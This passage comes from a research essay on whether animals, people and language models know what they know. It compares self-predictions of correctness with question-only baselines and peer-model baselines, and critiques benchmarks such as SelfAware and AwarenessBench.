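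They then fitted a model in which the animal monitors its uncertainty and declines whenever its impression falls between two confidence limits. This model also had two adjustable settings, and its average error was 1.4 points. When they fitted it to the associative model's predictions instead of the macaque's data, the average difference was only 0.13 points. The two models produce nearly the same curve, so neither fit shows how the macaque made its decisions.

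Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer neither model. They compare the usual inference to seeing someone with an umbrella and concluding that it is raining, when the person might be using it for shade. That is a good argument against treating the associative model as proof of conditioning, but a baseline doesn't need to prove conditioning. If a simple associative rule predicts the same behaviour as monitoring does, the behaviour can't be used to argue for monitoring, even if the animal does monitor itself.

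Separating the accounts requires conditions in which they predict different results. Smith's group created such a condition by withholding feedback until the end of each block of trials and then giving the rewards in scrambled order, which made it hard to learn which stimuli earned few rewards. One monkey still declined trials selectively. It declined equally often at a density where it got 92% of its answers right and at one where it got only 22% right. An animal avoiding unrewarding stimuli should have declined far more often at the second density. An associative model's predictions of the monkey's decline rate were off by about 7 percentage points on average across the 31 sparsest of the 41 density levels.

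The monkey's doubts didn't track its accuracy well either. They seem to have centred on where it mistakenly placed the boundary between sparse and dense. Only one monkey showed this pattern, and a more elaborate associative model might fit it. But Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, also found that monkeys declined the hardest trials in new tasks with delayed feedback. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, replied that simple reinforcement learning could explain even this.

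Smith and colleagues report that giving monkeys a second task to do at the same time disrupted their decisions to decline far more than their judgements of sparse and dense. A model that treats all three choices as learned responses to a stimulus does not explain this difference. The result suggests that declining relies more on working memory or attention, though a decision can use both without involving a thought about one's own mind.

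Smith and colleagues also point to a 2015 study in which Basile, Hampton and others tested several specific alternative explanations on macaques, including response competition, posture and cues from the animals' own behaviour. They found no support for these and consistent support for metacognition. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, there is now a consensus that low-level associative learning can't fully explain the behaviour, but none of the main experimental designs rules out every other explanation.

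### Cues in human judgements

A person's report of confidence doesn't show where the confidence comes from. When someone can't recall a name but feels that she knows it, she might be detecting the name in her memory. The psychologist Asher Koriat (1993) proposed that she instead infers that she knows it from whatever the question brings to mind, such as a first letter or a related fact, and from how easily it comes. In his account, wrong fragments strengthen the feeling as much as right ones do. This helps explain the standard finding that feelings of knowing predict later performance better than chance but far from perfectly.

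Koriat (1997) applied the same idea to people's judgements of how well they have learned something. Some cues come from the material, such as how closely two words are related, and others from the conditions of study, such as how often the words appeared. An observer could use both kinds. Other cues come from the learner's own experience, such as how readily a word comes to mind. A person's rating can combine all three kinds, just as a model's confidence can combine question-side and model-side information.

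The cues people use to judge their confidence can also mislead them. Koriat (2018) found that on questions most people get wrong, these cues make people more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. For example, Sydney comes to mind easily as the capital of Australia, which can make people who choose it more confident than those who hesitantly say Canberra. The models that Yax and colleagues trained behaved similarly when they stayed confident in an answer that was consistent but wrong. Self-knowledge scores therefore depend on how many such questions a test contains, and the same people could score much worse if most of the questions were misleading.

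### Other people as a baseline

If people infer what they know from cues, other people might be able to predict it just as well. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) tested this in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*. They point out that "privileged access" can mean knowledge that others couldn't possibly have, such as how someone's pain feels, but they use it in the weaker sense of knowledge that others happen to lack.

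The researchers asked 168 undergraduates general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of Chile, until each had failed to answer a set number of them. The students then compared the questions they had missed, saying which answers they were more likely to recognise, and the researchers turned these comparisons into a ranking. Each student then took one of four tests on the missed questions. One group picked the answer from four options and another from eight. A third group saw the answers briefly and tried to recall them later, and the fourth tried to identify each answer as it flashed on a screen for longer each time.

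Nelson and colleagues compared the student's own ranking with two others. One used the average feeling of knowing among other people who had failed to recall the same answer. The other used base-rate item difficulty, the share of people in an earlier sample who had recalled the answer.

They measured each ranking's success with a gamma correlation. Among pairs of questions that differ in both ranking and result, gamma is the share ranked correctly minus the share ranked in the wrong order. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as chance. Halving gamma and adding 0.5 gives the probability that the higher-ranked question in such a pair had the better result. This is close to an AUROC, except that it leaves out ties.

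| Predictor of the student's result | Mean gamma | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate item difficulty | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Other people's feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 0.56 |

The students' own feelings of knowing predicted their results better than other people's feelings of knowing did, but worse than item difficulty, measured by how many people knew the answer. Both differences were statistically significant overall, but item difficulty was clearly better only in the two recognition tests. In the relearning test, item difficulty and the students' own feelings of knowing predicted results equally well.

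Nelson and colleagues checked whether inconsistency explained why the students' judgements did worse than item difficulty. When some students repeated a sample of their comparisons, they gave the same answer 83% of the time, and most of the changes involved questions that were tied or adjacent in their ranking. Item difficulty still did better on questions that were further apart, so inconsistency wasn't the main reason. The students seem to have relied on cues that they shared with others but that were only loosely related to the truth. Their rankings correlated at 0.41 with other people's feelings of knowing, compared with 0.28 with their own results.

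The students still had some private information. When Nelson and colleagues looked only at pairs of questions of similar difficulty, the students' own rankings had a mean gamma of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for item difficulty, which was not significantly different from zero. A student might know, for example, that she had taken a geography course and would do better on geography questions, which a national average could not reflect. Item difficulty scored 0.28 on pairs that the students had ranked as ties, so each predictor contained information that the other lacked. People can therefore have some self-knowledge and still lose to a baseline overall, and comparing only the overall scores would miss it.

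Base rates come from many people's results, which the students never saw. Comparing a person with a single observer tests privileged access more directly. Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, had 106 people try to answer general-knowledge questions and then predict which of the missed answers they would recognise. An observer who had watched each person's attempts also predicted which answers that person would recognise, as did a judge who knew almost nothing about the person.

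The people themselves did best, followed by the observers and then the judges. Both the people's and the observers' predictions were related to visible behaviour, such as whether the person had given a wrong answer or none, how long they took before giving up, and how plausible their wrong answers were. The observers' lead over the judges shows how much can be learned from a person's behaviour. The people's lead over the observers is evidence of privileged access in Nelson and colleagues' weaker sense, although some of it may have come from remembering which courses they had taken rather than from sensing what was in their memory.

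## Building a baseline that sees only the question

When students predicted which answers they would recognise, the general difficulty of the questions predicted their results better than they did. Researchers can set up the same contest for a language model. A question-only baseline predicts whether the model will answer correctly from the question alone, without the model's answer, confidence or hidden states. Building one takes four steps:

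1. Put a large set of questions to the model under test (the target) and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Turn each question into numbers without using the target. These can be simple features, such as subject, format and length, or an embedding, which is a vector that a separate language model computes to represent the meaning of a text.
3. Train a classifier on some of the questions to predict from these numbers whether the target was right.
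4. Score the classifier on the remaining questions, using the same measure as for the target's confidence.

The classifier is trained on the target model's past results, so it can learn, for example, that the model is strong in science and weak in history. It doesn't need access to the model's internals. The baseline represents an outsider who has seen those results and is now reading a new question.

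If the target answers each question several times, all the answers to one question must go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, the classifier can recognise a question from training and repeat its label. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that this kind of leak inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

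### What a classifier can learn from the question

Seo and colleagues searched for shortcuts in the datasets that researchers use to test whether a model's errors are predictable. One shortcut, which they call the "broken question" problem, arises when a question has many right answers but the answer key lists only one. The question about Daniel Bernoulli's field, for which physics is the only accepted answer, comes from ParaRel, a collection of short factual prompts. Other questions about people's fields of work have the same fault, so a classifier can learn to predict that the model will fail on any question of this type. An even worse example, from SimpleQuestions, is "What is a TV action show?", for which the only accepted answer is *Genji Tsushin Agedama*.

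A predictor that exploits these faults will do well until someone corrects the answer key. Mintaka, another question set, mostly avoids the problem by including details that leave only one right answer. One question, for example, is to name the director of *Goodfellas* who went to New York University's film school.

Labels can also be wrong even when the answer key is correct. Kirin found that with a limit of 224 tokens per answer, a model got 60.6% of a set of school maths problems right. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were right. Many of the original errors occurred only because the model hit the token limit, so a classifier could have predicted them by spotting problems that need long solutions.

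Even with perfect labels, a classifier can use a question's domain as a shortcut. When Seo and colleagues sorted Llama-3-8B's ParaRel answers by domain, accuracy within each domain tended towards 0% or 100%, so a classifier that recognises the domain can predict whether most answers are correct. It will fail on the exceptions, which are the cases where self-knowledge would be most useful. If a model gets most history questions wrong but can answer one about Abraham Lincoln, a classifier that relies on domain will wrongly predict that it can't.

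Accuracy also varies with the type of question. On Mintaka, Llama-3-8B answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of questions whose answer was a number. Other clues include whether the answer changes over time ("How old is Barack Obama?"), whether the question asks for a preference, and how complicated it is. Seo and colleagues expect that some shortcuts remain undiscovered. A classifier trained on the questions can exploit these too, which is the main reason to train one instead of checking for known shortcuts one by one.

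### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Seo and colleagues build this baseline with sBERT, an embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times smaller than Llama-3-8B. They train a small neural network to predict the target's correctness from sBERT's embedding of the question. The network's score on the test questions is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They then train a network of the same design on the target's hidden states and subtract the AQE from this second network's score. They treat the difference as the contribution of model-side information, though AUROC scores aren't strictly additive.

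For Llama-3-8B, the AQE is an AUROC of 0.826 on ParaRel and just under 0.7 on Mintaka, SimpleQuestions and Explain (a set of requests for longer explanations). Earlier papers reported scores above 0.80 on datasets of this kind. A predictor that has never had contact with the target could achieve much of this performance, so the scores are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they appear when compared with the chance level of 0.5.

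The subtraction works only if sBERT captures everything about the question that helps to predict the result and shares no knowledge with the target. Seo and colleagues argue that sBERT recognises simple properties such as domain as well as a large model does, and that it is too small to have stored many facts, so its knowledge should be independent of the target's.

If the first condition fails, the difference will be too large. Suppose Llama's hidden states encode that one painter is far more obscure than another, but sBERT's embeddings don't. The probe will use this information, and the difference will include the resulting gain as self-knowledge, even though any well-read person could have supplied the same information. If the second condition fails, the difference will be too small. When an embedding model has stored some of the same facts as the target, its familiarity with a name can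 help predict the target's. The baseline's score will then reflect information that might also be available inside the target.

With a model as small as sBERT, the first failure seems more likely. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used an embedding model with eight billion parameters, about the same size as its three target models. Probes on the targets' hidden states had only a small advantage over the embedding model on factual questions and none on mathematics.

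But a model that large can store many facts, so this baseline is less likely to meet the second condition. Ashuach and colleagues point out that language models of similar size agree about 80% of the time on which factual questions they get right, so one model's knowledge can stand in for another's. A small lead over a large embedding model is therefore hard to interpret, while failing to beat sBERT undermines any claim of self-knowledge. Running both would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

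### Why the score falls and the gap grows

The ParaRel experiment shows how much of a good score can come from the domain of the questions. Seo and colleagues used a version with 25,133 prompts in 31 domains. In the original split, the training and test questions come from the same 15 domains. In the revised split, the test questions come from the other 16, so a classifier can't have learned how well the target does in them.

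| AUROC for Llama-3-8B on ParaRel | Question-only baseline | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Same domains in training and test | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| Different domains in training and test | 0.576 | 0.703 |

Both predictors do worse in new domains, but the probe's lead over the baseline roughly doubles, from 0.06 to 0.13. The 70-billion-parameter version of the model shows the same pattern. Its baseline falls from 0.860 to 0.533 and its probe from 0.899 to 0.687.

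The example of the model that is strong in science and weak in history shows the reason most clearly. The subject-heading rule has an AUROC of 0.80. It correctly ranks 64% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and leaves 32% tied.

Suppose the hidden states also contain a cue about whether the model has stored the fact, and the cue ranks the right answer higher in 70% of all pairs. A probe that ranks by subject and uses the cue to break ties scores 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.70 = 0.864. This is only 0.064 higher than the rule's score, because the probe uses the cue only in the 32% of pairs that tie on subject.

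If the test uses subjects that neither predictor has seen, the rule's score falls to 0.5. The probe can then use only the cue, and its score falls by 0.164 to 0.70. Its lead over the rule still grows to 0.20, even though the cue is just as good as before.

In the example, the gap triples even though the cue stays equally good. The larger gaps therefore don't necessarily mean that predictors rely more on model-side information when the question has fewer shortcuts, which is how Seo and colleagues interpret them. The two ParaRel tests also use different questions, so some of the change may come from the domains.

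The probe's lead doesn't always grow when the test moves to new domains. On Explain, it fell from 0.153 to 0.067. On Mintaka, after Seo and colleagues had removed the yes-or-no and numerical questions, it stayed almost unchanged at 0.11. The lead on Explain may have fallen because the probe had learned finer distinctions between kinds of question than sBERT could represent, and these stopped working in new domains. A lead that persists in new domains is better evidence of model-side information than one that appears only when the domains match.

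Confidence scores need the same comparison. Seo and colleagues also tested a measure that averages the probabilities of the model's most likely first tokens when it is told to answer in one word. On ParaRel, this scored 0.692 with shared domains and 0.731 with new ones. They don't compare it with the AQE because, they argue, a single number can't hold information such as the question's domain. But the subject-heading rule also produces a single number, which encodes only the domain.

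The model's confidence does far worse than the question-only baseline with shared domains (0.692 against 0.826), but far better with new domains (0.731 against 0.576), where it also beats the probe. A company would therefore do better with the baseline if its questions always come from the same 15 domains, and with the model's confidence if it expects unfamiliar questions.

### Testing on a new dataset

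Some researchers test a predictor on a new dataset instead of on new domains within one dataset. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of six open models on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The probe checks whether the model's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, is closer to the average for questions it gets right or for those it gets wrong. Their question-only baseline, which they call an assessor, is a classifier trained on embeddings from an OpenAI model. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage.

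The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the choice of test questions matters:

| Test questions (AUROC) | Stated confidence | Question-only baseline | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.502 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.499 | 0.630 | 0.722 |
| Countries that cities are in | 0.500 | 0.663 | 0.732 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.680 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.623 | 0.528 | 0.858 |
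| School maths problems | 0.540 | 0.558 | 0.534 |

On TriviaQA, the question-only baseline beat the probe for five of the six models. It also beat all six models' stated confidence, which scored between 0.50 and 0.64. The comparison with stated confidence was uneven, because the baseline had learned from thousands of marked answers and the models stated their confidence without such training.

The probe did better on most of the new datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's competence that isn't present in the question. The result is consistent with this, but the question could also contain clues that are hard to extract from the particular embedding used.

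Arithmetic is the clearest example. The probe's lead is largest there, at 0.33, yet the wording alone shows that "What is 5 plus 2?" is easier than a sum with several long numbers. An embedding that represents meaning may barely encode the number of digits, and a classifier trained on trivia is unlikely to have learned to use it. Before crediting the model with knowledge of its own arithmetic ability, a researcher should try a baseline that counts digits and operations. For the other datasets, the researcher could train the baseline on some marked questions of the new kind and check whether the probe still outperforms it.

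### Comparing two answers to the same question

Holding the question fixed also rules out question-side information. If a model answers the same question several times and is right only some of the time, a researcher can check whether a predictor scores the right answers higher than the wrong ones. A question-only baseline scores exactly 0.5 on this test because its input is the same for every answer.

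Kirin used this test on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that solved logic puzzles. A probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it gave an answer. On the first set of puzzles, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities.

The first comparison, which seemed to show a large advantage, had left out the difficulty of the puzzles. On 1,164 further questions, Kirin added simple facts about the question to the token probabilities, and this baseline did about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its score by about 0.05, but this gain was too uncertain to distinguish from no improvement.

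When Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, however, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The puzzle's difficulty can't explain this. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which means much of the information was in the visible text, and the comparison didn't control for that.

The method also can't be used for predictions a model makes before it starts to answer. At that point the hidden state is the same for every attempt at a question, and the attempts differ only because the later tokens are sampled randomly. These predictions have to be compared across questions, so they still need a question-only baseline.

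### SelfAware and fixed labels

In some tests, the question alone determines the correct response, so a question-only predictor could in principle get a perfect score. SelfAware is an influential example. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected questions from websites such as Quora and kept 1,032 that three analysts agreed were unanswerable. Some ask about matters that science hasn't settled, such as whether we are alone in the universe. Others are philosophical, call for speculation about the future or ask for a personal preference. A few are maths problems with too little information.

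The dataset also includes 2,337 answerable questions from existing datasets, chosen because they were close in meaning to the unanswerable ones. The test measures whether a model expresses uncertainty about only the unanswerable questions. The model's score is F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it flags with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-4 scored 75.5% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.9%.

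Seo and colleagues object that this measures reading comprehension, since the labels don't depend on what the model knows. Recognising that a question has no agreed answer is useful in a chatbot, but it requires the model to understand only the question, not itself.

Fixed labels also penalise self-knowledge. Yin and colleagues assumed that models would know the answers to the answerable questions because Wikipedia contains them, but in their own results GPT-4 answered only 42.6% of these questions correctly. If it had known exactly which questions it couldn't answer correctly, it would have expressed uncertainty about the other 57.4%, and SelfAware would have counted all of these responses as mistakes.

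A model with GPT-4's accuracy and perfect self-knowledge would flag all 1,032 unanswerable questions and about 1,340 of the answerable ones. Its F1 would be 2 × 1,032 / (2 × 1,032 + 1,340), or about 61%. GPT-4 scored 14 points higher, so a model can lose points on this test by becoming more honest about what it doesn't know.

A better test would label each question by whether the target model can answer it. Building a question-only baseline starts with this labeling, which must be redone for every model.

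### AwarenessBench and the missing baselines

Labelling questions separately for each model solves SelfAware's problem, but the test still needs a suitable baseline, as *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows. *AwarenessBench* tested 18 models on 15 abilities, including "knowledge boundary". The task for this ability uses 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 255 very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

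Each model first answers a question. In a separate conversation, it sees the question again and says, yes or no, whether it thinks it knows how to solve it. It earns a point if it says yes to a question it got right or no to one it got wrong. The score is the percentage of possible points earned, averaged over five attempts at each question.

Li and colleagues compare the models with a "random baseline" of 20.2% and with groups of high-school students, PhD students and engineers. They don't explain how they arrived at 20.2%. That figure is too low for judging self-knowledge, because a model that answers yes or no by tossing a coin will be right half the time, however many questions it can solve.

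Always giving the same answer can score higher than flipping a coin. A model that solves 25% of the questions scores 75% by always predicting failure, and one that solves 60% scores 60% by always predicting success. The best constant answer never scores below 50%, so scoring above 20.2% is almost no evidence of whether a model can recognize the limits of its knowledge.

Mixing two question sets adds a shortcut. Li and colleagues used the same questions to test confidence, and explain that they chose the two sets because one tends to produce high confidence and the other low. Suppose a model solves 80% of the GPQA-Diamond questions and 20% of those from Humanity's Last Exam. It solves 46% overall, so it would score 54% by always saying no. It would score 80% by saying yes to everything that looks like GPQA-Diamond and no to everything else, without assessing its knowledge of any individual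 question.

Comparing against the human groups doesn't solve this problem, because people can use the same shortcuts. A high-school student given questions written to be too hard for experts can say no every time and usually be right. The comparison is also small, since each participant saw only 15 of the 453 questions in this task.

The knowledge-boundary task would be much more informative if it reported three more scores for each model: the best constant answer, the best rule based on which set a question comes from, and a classifier trained on the text of the questions. None of these requires running the models again, because the benchmark already contains the questions and a record of which ones each model got right. With only 453 questions, the classifier would have to be simple, and the researchers would need to train it several times, holding out a different group of questions each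 time, so that each question is tested once.

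## Testing whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

A question-only baseline is limited by how well it represents the question, and an embedding may miss clues such as the number of digits in a sum. One remedy is a peer-model baseline, which uses another language model as the observer. That model can process the question about as well as the target can, but its only information about the target comes from the target's past results.

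### The crossed design

Suppose model A predicts its own results better than model B predicts them. A may have private information about itself, or it may just be better at this kind of prediction. To separate these explanations, researchers train each model to predict both A and B from the same records. This gives four scores, such as these invented AUROCs:

| Predictor | A's results | B's results |
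|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.74 | 0.76 |

B predicts both models' results better than A does, but its lead is only 0.02 on A's results, compared with 0.06 on B's. If the models differed only in predictive skill, the two gaps should be about the same.

A model's lead is how much better it predicts its own results than the other model does, and the self-advantage is the average of the two leads. Here the leads are −0.02 for A and +0.06 for B, so the self-advantage is 0.02. B's greater skill at prediction lowers A's lead and raises B's, so averaging roughly cancels its effect. The cancellation isn't exact because skill may help more with one model's results than with the other's. Each lead compares both predictors on the same results, so it doesn't matter if one model's results are harder to predict.

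The model and the observer predicting it need the same training examples. Under Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition of introspection, the observer also can't use more computation than the model.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used this design to test whether models can predict their own behavior. They described a prompt, such as a list of animals to continue, and asked the model for the second character of the response it would give. They then ran the prompt in a separate conversation to check the prediction. They asked about a property of the response because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the hypothetical and answer the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

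Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common response. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned another model on the same examples. They tested both on new kinds of prompt, such as sequences of animals when the training data had included sequences of countries and colours.

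| Predictor | Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model did, by 16.7 points for Llama and 12.8 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, but a difference in general skill can't explain why each model was better at predicting itself. More training didn't close the gap in a separate test, where GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The self-prediction advantage was much smaller for GPT-3.5, at 0.8 points.

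After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, Binder and colleagues also changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised its earlier behaviour should have kept predicting it.

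They suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then report its second letter, "u". Another model would have to work out which mountain the first tends to name. If this is right, self-prediction gives a model privileged access without requiring a second-order representation, because the model only has to begin answering. Lindsey similarly thinks models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but he sees no evidence here that they are explicitly aware of their own processing.

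Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They did no better than always guessing the most common response when asked to predict the name of a story's main character, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response. These properties depend on many words of output, which a model can't generate internally before it replies.

Binder and colleagues report that most models didn't beat the baseline at predicting whether their own answers would be correct, the task closest to metacognition. Simulating an answer shows what the answer will be, but not whether it is true. Llama also had no advantage at predicting whether it would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?". It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, was right 76.5% of the time.

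### How similar should the peer be?

Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o does only because GPT-4o is less similar to Llama. A close relative of Llama would have the same advantage over GPT-4o. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by including models that were almost identical to the one being predicted. Their 21 open models included versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

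"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" measured each model's preference between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence in two ways, by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to them and by asking it which was better English. It then correlated each model's stated preferences with every model's probabilities, including its own. The correlation was higher for more similar models, but a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than similarity predicted. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, gave the same result.

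This shows that researchers need to control for similarity, but it isn't strong evidence against Binder and colleagues' result. Song, Mahowald and Hu didn't train their models to predict themselves. In the grammar experiment, the correlations were never above 0.25, even within a model, so the models showed little self-knowledge and any advantage would have been hard to detect.

A near-copy is also hard to interpret as a baseline. Two versions of OLMo will often complete a sentence with the same word, so a version that simulates itself will also predict the other. If a model predicted itself better than its near-copy did, that would be strong evidence of privileged access, but if it didn't, that might mean only that the near-copy's internal states contain the same information.

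Later tests on other kinds of behaviour have mostly found no self-advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's response. In both cases, the other model predicted these effects as well as the model itself did.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) had models estimate how likely an edit to a prompt was to change an answer. A Qwen model could predict Llama better than Llama predicted itself, but when Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B were paired, each predicted itself better than the other did. Whether a study finds a self-advantage can therefore depend on which pair of models it tests.

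In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their own past behaviour and predicted their behaviour on new questions. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 made the predictions from the same records. The models also predicted themselves from their own records no better than they predicted other models from those models' records. Claude being better at analysing records could explain the first result, but it less easily explains the second.

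The main contrary result comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which a predictor read a model's explanation of one of its answers and then tried to predict the model's behaviour. In all five model families, predictions improved more when the model itself had written the explanation than when another model had explained the same answer. However, the other models came from different families, so similarity might account for some of the difference.

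### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the crossed design to correctness. They used questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions covering dozens of subjects, and fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether each of the two models would answer correctly. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Qwen predicted its own correctness with 83.1% accuracy, and Llama predicted Qwen's with 82.8%.

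These accuracies say little by themselves. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and Qwen 83.5%, so a rule that always predicts success would do about as well as either model. The AUROCs are more informative, because such a rule would score 0.5:

| Predictor | Llama's results, answer hidden | Qwen's results, answer hidden | Llama's results, answer shown | Qwen's results, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
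| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

With the answer hidden, Llama scores 0.006 lower than Qwen at predicting Llama's results, and Qwen scores 0.031 higher than Llama at predicting Qwen's. The average self-advantage is just over 0.01. The same calculation gives 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.013 for the two models that Kadavath and colleagues compared in 2022.

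Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. Any one of these differences could be noise, but all four are positive. If models do have an advantage in predicting themselves, it is small enough that a company choosing a predictor could ignore it.

### Why the answer has to be hidden

When Xiao and colleagues showed the predictors Llama's answers, Qwen's AUROC on them rose to 0.875, above Llama's own 0.788. Qwen knows more of the material, so it can grade Llama's answers. If Llama picks B on a chemistry question and Qwen knows that the answer is C, Qwen can predict that Llama is wrong without knowing anything about Llama.

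The effect is even clearer between models of different sizes. Gemma3-4B judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, while Gemma3-27B judged the same answers with 83.1% accuracy. In a comparison like this, the larger model's greater knowledge could hide a real self-advantage. If the target were the more knowledgeable model and researchers ran the test in only one direction, the difference in knowledge could also create a false self-advantage.

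Even the crossed design doesn't fully fix the problem, because the mistaken belief that led a model to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right when the model judges it. Another model with different mistaken beliefs may catch the error. This may be why Qwen was better at judging Llama's answers than its own (0.875 against 0.838). With the answers shown, the average self-advantage is about −0.02.

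Hiding the answer prevents a predictor from grading it, but also limits the test to predictions made before answering. This version of the test will therefore miss any private information a model gains while working out its answer.

### Training a predictor on many models' records

A peer can be trained on other models' results as well as the target's. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, each labeled with the model it came from. With answers hidden, this copy predicted Llama-3.1-8B's results with an AUROC of 0.781, while a copy trained only on Llama's record reached 0.735. The gain of 0.046 is several times the self-advantage in any of their pairs.

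One model's record contains a single result for each training question, which reflects both the question's difficulty and that model's particular weaknesses. Results from eight models better indicate which questions are hard for language models in general. Psychologists similarly found that the share of people who knew an answer predicted students' results better than the students' own feelings of knowing did.

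Part of the gain came from longer training, because the combined record was about eight times as large. In a version with the answers shown, the eight-model predictor led by 0.033, but the lead fell to 0.018 when Xiao and colleagues let both predictors train until they stopped improving.

The eight-model predictor also worked on models that weren't in its training data. When shown the answers, it predicted Phi-3-mini's results with an AUROC of 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. It transferred less well to a new dataset. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA.

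A researcher who claims privileged access should include a peer trained on many records, because a target that beats a peer trained only on the target's record may do so only because the peer had too little data. To measure the self-advantage, the researcher should also train the target on the same records. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of being the target with the effect of having more data.

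### Looking only at disagreements

Ashuach and colleagues argue that a peer model can look better informed about the target than it is, because one model's knowledge can be a proxy for another's. If Gemma's hidden states encode which facts Gemma has stored, a probe can use them to predict Llama's results, and a probe on Llama's own hidden states will gain little advantage from any private signal they contain.

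One study tested this with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, it trained probes to predict whether the model would answer correctly, using either the model's own hidden states at the end of the question or another model's hidden states on the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own states had no consistent advantage. Gemma's states predicted its own correctness slightly better than the other models' states did on the factual questions, but they were also usually the best at predicting the other two models' correctness, which suggests that Gemma's representations are better in general.

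The target and peer models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Ashuach and colleagues rescored the probes they had trained on all the questions, using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On TriviaQA, this left between 1,588 and 2,320 of 10,000 questions, depending on the pair of models.

The table gives the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best peer probe, using the best layer for each. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, was also available as a peer.

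| Target | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | MATH, all | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.031 | +0.081 | −0.004 | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | +0.030 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | +0.039 | +0.004 | +0.011 |

On questions where the models disagreed, the target's own probe scored 0.030 to 0.081 higher than the peers' probes, for all three models on all three factual datasets. When averaged over layers, the difference was 0.015 to 0.034. There was no clear difference on MATH, a set of competition problems. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, the peers' probes scored 0.090 to 0.145 higher, though each pair of the three models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

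Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of whether they will recall a fact but not of whether they will solve a maths problem. This is plausible, since models happen to learn different facts in training, while a long calculation is hard for most models.

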